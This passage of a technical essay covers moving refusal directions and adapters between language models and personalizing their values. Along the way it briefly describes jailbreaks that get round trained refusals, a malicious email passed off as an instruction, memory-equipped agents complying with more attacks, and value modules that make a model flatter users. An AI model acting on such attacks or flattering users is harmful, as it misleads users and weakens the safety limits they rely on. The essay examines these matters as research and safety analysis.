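Swapping halved the language-trained Llama's unsafe answers and did better than plain addition. In Qwen, most of the improvement came from Korean, where whole-layer swapping cut unsafe answers from 40.1% to 6.8%. Answers in Swahili became slightly less safe.

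The language scores are limited evidence that the swap preserves new language skills, because language training lowered both of Llama's scores and barely raised Qwen's. The model with only English safety training was about as safe as the hybrids or safer, and its language scores were at most 2.2 points lower, so an operator might reasonably have used that model instead of making the swap.

A tradition module would also have to handle differences in values between language communities, a difficulty that refusal largely avoids because instructions for making a bomb are dangerous in any language. A module trained on English examples may recommend an English-speaking church's idea of family duty to a congregation in Seoul.

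### To a newer release

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added the whole instruction-tuning update from Llama 3.0 to the pretrained-only Llama 3.1. The instruction-following score rose from 36% to 83%, slightly above the 81% of Llama 3.1's own instruction-tuned version. On a hard math test, the resulting model scored 30%, close to the 29% of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 and far below the 50% of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. A transferred update apparently carries over the limits of the old training.

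To see when this works, the team fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pretraining of one model, OLMo 2 7B, and swapped the resulting updates among them. Before fine-tuning, the last checkpoint solved 65.5% of school math problems. Adding the update from the checkpoint just before it raised this to 77.1%, compared with 75.5% from fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. Adding an update from much earlier in pretraining lowered it to 17.3%. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models whose weights are close together, in a region where mixtures of the two models also perform well. A supplier with access to both base models could check for this by averaging their weights and testing the result.

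An old update can still be of some use when the match is bad. When the team trained further after adding the early update, accuracy reached 78.7%. But their main experiments measured knowledge, reasoning, math and instruction following, so they don't show whether refusals or values transferred as well.

### Across sizes and families

Abu Shairah and colleagues swapped refusal directions between the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, whose activation vectors happen to have the same number of dimensions. In the smaller model, the share of successful HarmBench attacks fell from 7.2% to 1.6% with its own direction and to 0.9% with the larger model's. In the larger model, it fell from 18.4% to 12.2% with its own direction and to 12.5% with the smaller model's. Scores on general tests changed by less than three points.

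This is surprising because there is no obvious reason for two separately trained models to use the same coordinates. The comparison has no random direction as a control, so a similar change to the weights in any direction might produce some of the improvement.

If the vectors have different lengths, researchers first need a translation. They run the same text through both models and fit a map from one set of activations to the other:

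$$a_{\text{new}} \approx Q\,a_{\text{old}} + c$$

A direction is a difference between activations, so the constant $c$ cancels and the translated direction is $Qv$. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used such a map to move a direction that suppresses refusal between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The moved direction worked as well as one extracted in the receiving model, though each data point is an average of only 15 answers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved directions for several behaviors between models of different widths in the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. The map can change a direction's strength, so *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) chooses the strength again after the transfer.

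Adapters need a translation in the other direction, from the new model's activations to the ones the adapter was trained on. If $Mx_{\text{new}} \approx x_{\text{old}}$, then replacing $BA$ with $BAM$ roughly preserves what the adapter does. Dinh and colleagues used this to move adapters from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-VL, a version that also accepts images, and then trained them further on ten text tasks. The moved adapters reached an average accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters trained from a random start. Only about 0.7 points of that gain came from the translation. The method also requires both models to have the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and matching layers, and a Llama model would not match Qwen2.5 in these ways.

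*Cross-LoRA* (2025) transfers adapters by aligning the main singular directions of the two models' weights, and reports strong transfer among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without any training data. But in Ramp Labs' *PorTAL*, a reimplementation of this method raised accuracy on Qwen3-8B only from 66.7% to 68.5%, while newly trained adapters reached 79.5%. The transferred adapter therefore achieved 14% of the gain from training new ones. The ratio of the two final accuracies is 86%, but that mostly reflects what the model could do without any adapter.

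PorTAL stores each task as 256 numbers. A shared network turns these into an adapter in a neutral format, and a thin final part fits the adapter to a particular model. Only the final part needs training for a new model. The shared network was trained only on smaller Qwen models, but this method recovered 98% of the gain on Qwen3-8B and 94% on Gemma-3-4B. The comparison with Cross-LoRA is uneven because PorTAL trained on up to 2,000 examples per task on the new model. PorTAL's advantage over ordinary adapters was needing about half as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

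All 14 tasks were multiple-choice, and only TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, comes close to testing values. The experiments that moved adapters or weight updates to a new release or model family measured task performance. The experiments that measured safety moved refusal directions, and none of them tested Schwartz values.

### What a supplier would have to redo

If the provider has only fine-tuned the old model, the supplier can try the existing direction first and adjust its strength. For a close successor, an old weight update may work or at least shorten retraining. For a different model family, the supplier will probably have to extract the direction again or train a new adapter.

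Extracting a direction again takes fairly little data. Herbster and colleagues and Abu Shairah and colleagues each needed only about 50 pairs of examples. The supplier would also have to search for the right layer, because honesty steering worked best at layer 26 of 80 in Llama but at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. Translation maps can save some work for a supplier with many modules. The maps of Rinaldi and colleagues and Dinh and colleagues depend only on the two base models, so the same map works for every module moved between them.

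Even if the module were translated perfectly, the supplier would have to reset its strength, because the module shifts a model's leanings by some amount and the new model starts with different leanings. Suppose the old model recommended staying near the parent in 30% of test dilemmas, and the tradition module raised this to 60%. If the new model already recommends staying in 50%, the same increase would take it to 80%, which the churches did not ask for. The supplier needs a target for how often the model recommends staying, and has to measure the new model with and without the module.

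The supplier also has to retest the side effects, including whether the model refuses harmful and harmless requests and whether the module interferes with any others the provider loads. The supplier needs the original examples and test questions for all of this work. A provider that bought only the finished file would have little to rebuild the module from.

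## What this means for giving each user their own values

The network of churches and the students' union need two versions of a model. A service that gave every user their own values could need a million, and its provider couldn't rebuild or check each one by hand whenever the base model changed.

The most literal design trains one adapter for each user. If each adapter took 35 megabytes, like the one for GPT-3, a million users would need 35 terabytes. Data would probably be a tighter limit than storage, because a value module may need a few thousand examples and most users will never supply that many. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces the private adapter with a code of eight numbers per user, while everyone shares the larger trained parts. At four bytes a number, a million codes fit in 32 megabytes. But the codes work only with the shared parts, so retraining those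 parts could change the results for every user.

A provider could instead train one module per value and mix the modules for each user, as *Personalized Soups* did by merging them. It could also use a value profile, a list of the values a user cares about, to control a pool of adapters. Or it could write the user's preferences into the prompt without any training.

### A value profile that controls the adapters

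Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *V-RoLoRA*, built and tested the profile design. A profile $v$ is a list of zeros and ones, one for each value. A church member's profile might have a 1 for tradition, conformity and benevolence and a 0 for the other seven Schwartz values. The profile sets how much each adapter in the pool contributes:

$$W(v) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_m g_m(v)\,B_mA_m, \qquad g(v) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_gEv + b)$$

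$W_0$ is the frozen matrix, $\alpha/r$ is a constant and $E$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts $W_g$, $b$ and the adapters. The shares $g_m(v)$ sum to 1 and stay the same for the whole answer.

Users can adjust the model's values, but not by swapping separate parts, because no adapter corresponds to a particular value. Training determines what each adapter contributes, so a provider has no file for a single tradition that it could replace with a better one. Even an empty profile doesn't restore the base model, because $\mathrm{softmax}(b)$ still gives the adapters shares that add up to 1.

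The team first trained the adapters and the router on short opinions labelled with the values they express. The resulting model could take a side for reasons that had little to do with the requested value. When asked to discuss student loan subsidies from the standpoint of security, it supported them because the loans were "no longer necessary". The team therefore added reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers for each prompt and profile, and a small classifier guessed which values each answer expressed. Training then favored answers whose guessed values, $\hat v$, matched the profile:

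$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[v_k = \hat v_k]$$

This is the share of the $K$ values on which the guess and the profile agree. After this stage, the model generated an argument that lower debt for graduates supports long-term economic stability.

The table compares V-RoLoRA with an ordinary adapter trained on prompts that state the profile in words. One test uses the ten Schwartz values and the other six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. Overall F1 pools every decision about whether an answer expresses a value, so common values dominate it, while averaged F1 gives each value equal weight.

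| Model and test | Profile in the prompt: overall F1 | Profile in the prompt: averaged F1 | V-RoLoRA: overall F1 | V-RoLoRA: averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, values | 0.472 | 0.403 | 0.548 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3-8B, morals | 0.437 | 0.414 | 0.445 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, values | 0.478 | 0.406 | 0.529 | 0.334 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, morals | 0.436 | 0.414 | 0.481 | 0.352 |

V-RoLoRA did better overall in all four cases, but its averaged F1 was lower in three of them, and the lowest of all eight methods in the study. Both the router and the reward contributed to the overall gain. For Qwen on the values test, the score fell from 0.548 to 0.481 without the router and to 0.503 without the reward.

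Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results for rare values to the classifier, which was trained on few examples of them and tends to predict common combinations. The reward formula may make this worse. If a profile includes only two of the ten values, an answer in which the classifier detects no values still matches on the other eight and earns 0.8, so the model gets little extra reward for expressing a value that the classifier often misses.

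The classifier used to train V-RoLoRA also scored the results, so those scores could overstate how well the method works. Human raters give some independent support. They preferred V-RoLoRA to every alternative more often than the reverse, choosing it in 38% to 65% of comparisons and the alternative in 27% to 39%, with the rest tied.

For a personalized service, the most important test used combinations of values that were missing from the training data. Putting the profile in the prompt worked better than V-RoLoRA on these combinations. The average overlap between requested and detected values was 0.37 versus 0.33 on the values test, and 0.34 versus 0.31 on the morals test. Users with unusual profiles have the most to gain from a model of their own, and these results suggest that a written description would serve them better than V-RoLoRA. A profile of zeros and ones also can't show that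 a user cares a little about tradition.

### How much is it worth to know the user?

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, put a number on the benefit. They used about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate what users like and how much they differ. In simplified form, the value of an answer to user $i$ is

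$$V_i = \beta_i \cdot x + \delta_m - w_i\,L(s)$$

where $x$ lists features such as length, links and tables, and $\beta_i$ contains the user's tastes for them. $\delta_m$ is the general appeal of model $m$. $L(s)$ is the penalty for an answer with accuracy score $s$, and $w_i$ is how much this user cares about accuracy. The chance that the user prefers answer A to answer B is then $1/(1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)})$, which is 50% when the two are equally good.

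The team simulated users with different tastes and predicted how often those users would prefer each service to one that always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the sample. The last three rows come from a smaller set of 100 prompts. On those prompts, picking the best of ten answers for the user also won 65% of the time.

| What the service does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
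| Picks the best of the ten answers for this user | 65% |
| Picks one model in advance, using the prompt and 40 past choices | 54% |
| States the user's tastes in the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% |
| Picks one model for the user in advance, then states the tastes | 72% |
| Picks the best of six models' answers, with and without stated tastes | 77% |

Most of the gain from choosing among the ten answers comes from knowing the user. But a service can get about the same benefit from one model and at most four plain sentences of instruction, such as a request for concise answers. The instructions were also specific to the person, since the adjusted answers won only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's tastes. A service can learn a user's tastes quickly, too. Forty choices between answers closed 58% of the gap between serving the average user and serving the individual.

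These results are predictions about simulated users, and nobody voted on the adjusted answers. Links account for 42% of the gain from stating tastes, and a link raises the model's score whether or not it works. If links had no value, stating tastes would win 61% of the time and choosing among ten answers would win 64%. We also can't tell from the votes whether a person's tastes are stable or change from day to day.

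More importantly, the tastes in the study concern style. A model can easily provide a table when asked because that doesn't conflict with anything else it tends to do. Giving more weight to family duty may conflict with the model's own leanings, and Han and Kocielnik's team found for agreeableness that a prompt can change how a model describes itself without changing its conduct. So the study doesn't show that prompts are enough for values, but it does give a provider good reason to try a prompt before training anything, and to use an adapter only if it does better than the prompt on the advice members actually receive.

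### What the weights could add

Wang and colleagues argue for using weights because control through a prompt can weaken when somebody shortens, rewords or removes the prompt. But their system needs the user's profile with every request, and a provider can attach a fixed paragraph just as reliably. Long conversations give a better reason to use weights, because the paragraph becomes a smaller part of what the model reads, but none of the V-RoLoRA results tests whether weights help there.

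An eight-number code may also be better for privacy, since it reveals less at a glance than a paragraph about someone's faith and family and leaves less to protect than a complete adapter. But *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* warns that user histories, codes and shared parts all need access controls. Users can also read a written profile and correct its mistakes, which few people could do with a matrix.

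The resources each method needs depend on how it is used. The model has to process a written profile with each conversation, whereas an adapter has to be trained, stored and rebuilt for every new base model. A four-sentence profile takes little compute to process and can be moved to another model without a translation map, though the provider still has to test how the new model responds to it.

The remaining argument for putting values in the weights is that it would be harder to talk a model out of them. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) makes this argument for models that imitate one particular person. An ordinary assistant takes instructions from whoever writes to it, so an attacker can pass off a malicious email as an instruction. Gwern argues that for a model trained to be one specific user, obeying a stranger's email would be absurd. He also argues that prompting a frozen model can't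 achieve this, partly because of the limits of context windows and of the training that turns models into assistants.

The idea is plausible, but developers already train refusals into the weights, and jailbreaks still get around them using only text. Training values into the weights might therefore make them harder to change without making them secure. Some resistance to change would also be unwelcome, because a church member who has changed their mind about family duty should be able to tell the model so and have it adjust.

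### Personalization can affect safety without any training

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and putting a user's preferences in the prompt instead may weaken them too. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested something close to this by comparing chat agents that store memories of their users with versions that had no memory. The agents with memories complied with more attacks in most categories of harm, even though the memories were harmless and nobody had tampered with them.

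The size of the effect depended on how the agents stored memories. Agents that retrieved detailed records of past events lost the most safety, while one that kept more abstract memories lost the least. This may be because details make a harmful request look legitimate. If an agent remembers that a user works in a pharmacy, for example, a question about lethal doses may seem like part of the job. A provider could therefore store "gives weight to family duty" rather than the conversations that revealed it, which would also help protect privacy.

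*CASTLE* (2026) found the opposite. All six models it compared scored higher on safety when they received profiles of the students they were talking to. The two results probably differ because the tests define safety differently. *CASTLE* tests safety tailored to individual students, so a model without a profile lacks information it needs to score well. For example, a student with a history of anxiety might need a gentler answer about exam stress. The same kind of detail could also make an attack more convincing, so a provider needs to run both kinds of test.

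### How many combinations would need testing?

Suppose a provider offers 20 value modules that users can each switch on or off. There are 190 possible pairs and $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. With a safety test of 1,840 harmful requests, like the one Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, testing each module alone requires 36,800 answers, testing every pair requires about 350,000, and testing every combination requires about 1.9 billion. If each module has five settings, including off, the number of combinations rises to about 95 trillion.

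Certifying modules one at a time would avoid all this if the results added up. Let $H(S)$ be the share of harmful requests that the model answers when it has the set $S$ of modules loaded. It is always possible to write

$$H(S) = H(\varnothing) + \sum_{i\in S}\delta_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}}\delta_{ij} + \dots$$

Here $H(\varnothing)$ is the rate with no modules, $\delta_i$ is the change that module $i$ causes alone, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the extra change when $i$ and $j$ are together. The dots stand for effects that appear only in groups of three or more. Someone who tests modules separately measures $H(\varnothing)$ and each $\delta_i$ and assumes the rest is negligible.

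Suppose no pair adds or removes more than $\varepsilon$ and larger groups have no effects of their own. With $n$ modules loaded, the prediction is then wrong by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 percentage points, the error is at most 0.3 points for three modules but could reach 19 points for all 20. Interference small enough to ignore in a pair may be serious in a large set. The 19-point figure is a worst case, since some of the effects would probably cancel.

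Establishing that $\varepsilon$ is so small is also hard. If a model answers 5% of harmful requests, a test with 1,840 requests has a standard error of about half a point, five times the effect being measured. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 47,500 requests for each version.

A provider also can't assume that testing modules in pairs is enough. When Zong and colleagues copied blocks into a Llama model, the blocks together restored far more refusals than the sum of their separate effects, although they were parts of one fine-tune rather than separate value modules. Yang and colleagues' merged model became slightly less safe, even though its harmlessness module had improved safety on its own. The gated skill modules are the encouraging exception, but they depended on triggers that values don't have.

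A provider can reduce the number of module sets it has to test by limiting what users may combine. If each user can load at most three of the 20 modules, only 1,351 sets remain, including the one with no modules. Testing all of them takes about 2.5 million answers, which is a lot but feasible.

| Design | What the provider stores for each user | Versions to test |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter per user | A complete adapter | One for every user |
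| Mixture of 20 shared modules, on or off | 20 switches | 1,048,576 |
| Profile of ten values, on or off | Ten switches | 1,024 |
| Written preferences | A few sentences | No limit |

V-RoLoRA looks best here because a provider could test every profile. Written preferences don't change the weights, so they can't permanently damage the model, but testers can only try a sample of what users might write.

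### What should users be able to change?

OpenAI fixes some limits and lets users and developers adjust the rest. In October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command much the same.

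Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 also sets fixed limits by banning certain actions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the code's aim as meaningful human control over superintelligence and says it will guide models from 2027.

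OpenAI's scheme would allow the church network to ask for advice that gives weight to tradition. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. A model would therefore break the rule if it quietly began to recommend staying near the parent because a user had mentioned chapel.

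A document can put fixed limits and adjustable preferences in separate sections, but the two may not be separate in the model's weights. Refusal appears to share neurons with helpfulness, so an adapter for a particular tradition could weaken the fixed limits without anyone asking for it, even though the written rule stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and how far they depart from it could vary from one user's adapter to the next.

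This is a reason to enforce part of the floor somewhere the adapter can't affect. A filter that reads only the finished answer, as VISA's rewriter does, would suit this better than a gate that reads activations the adapter may alter. The filter will still make mistakes, and advice that is subtly bad for an ageing parent may contain nothing it can detect.

Gwern wants much closer personalization, with a model that imitates one user's personality, values and preferences. An agent that shares its user's goals has less reason to work against that user. Gwern accepts that this can't solve the larger problems of AI alignment, and rates the proposal as only "possible".

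Imitating a whole person changes more of the model at once than adding a single tradition module does, so shared machinery is a bigger problem for this proposal. Even Wu and colleagues' emotionally neutral adapters made two of three models less likely to suggest that distressed users seek help, apparently because the models had learned to speak as a person. A model of a particular person could lose such habits in the same way. It might also pick up the person's carelessness with their values, and a faithful copy of someone who wants to hurt others would have the same aim. An independent floor is therefore more necessary for close imitation than for modest personalization.

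Another risk is that users will get what they like instead of what helps them. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy, although errors by the model that judged accuracy may explain part of this. A service that followed those users' tastes could choose a false answer over a true one because the false one was better formatted. In the simulation, choosing answers for each user also meant choosing models with lower benchmark scores, 63 on average compared with 70. That may be worthwhile when the difference is in tone or layout, but accuracy should probably be one of the fixed limits.

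A module meant to give a model a tradition's values could also make it flatter users if the module picks up deference from its training examples. The provider should test whether the model will tell a church member that a plan is unwise by the tradition's standards. If the model recommends whatever the member already prefers, the module has made it agree with the user rather than apply the tradition.

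Isolation is harder to measure, since each answer may be fine on its own. A member who receives traditional advice for years may seldom see how someone outside the church would think about the same choice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those whose models were personalized, using either past conversations or a survey, differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. Five days is too short to show what happens to a community, but the differences suggest that the effects reach beyond the answers themselves. A provider could tell members that the advice comes from a particular perspective and let them see the answer without that perspective, which is easy while the module is separate.

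Misuse may not require a hostile module. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* notes that a system that learns from a user's history can absorb bias or manipulation in the data. Someone with access to a member's account could feed the system months of slanted conversations, and what it learned would look like an ordinary preference.

In each of these cases, the provider needs to measure safety on the assembled model, including the base model, its modules and their strengths, the prompt and the stored memories. A certificate for the tradition module applies only to the model it was tested on. For the churches and the students' union, this means two full sets of tests, repeated whenever any part changes. The tests should cover harmful requests, harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and the personal advice members will ask for.

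With a million users, the same standard would require 1.84 billion answers for the harmful requests alone, so a provider would probably have to offer a limited set of tested combinations. Users could still adjust tone and format within limits the provider has sampled. Anyone who wanted another combination would have to wait for it to be tested or use a model whose safety nobody had measured.
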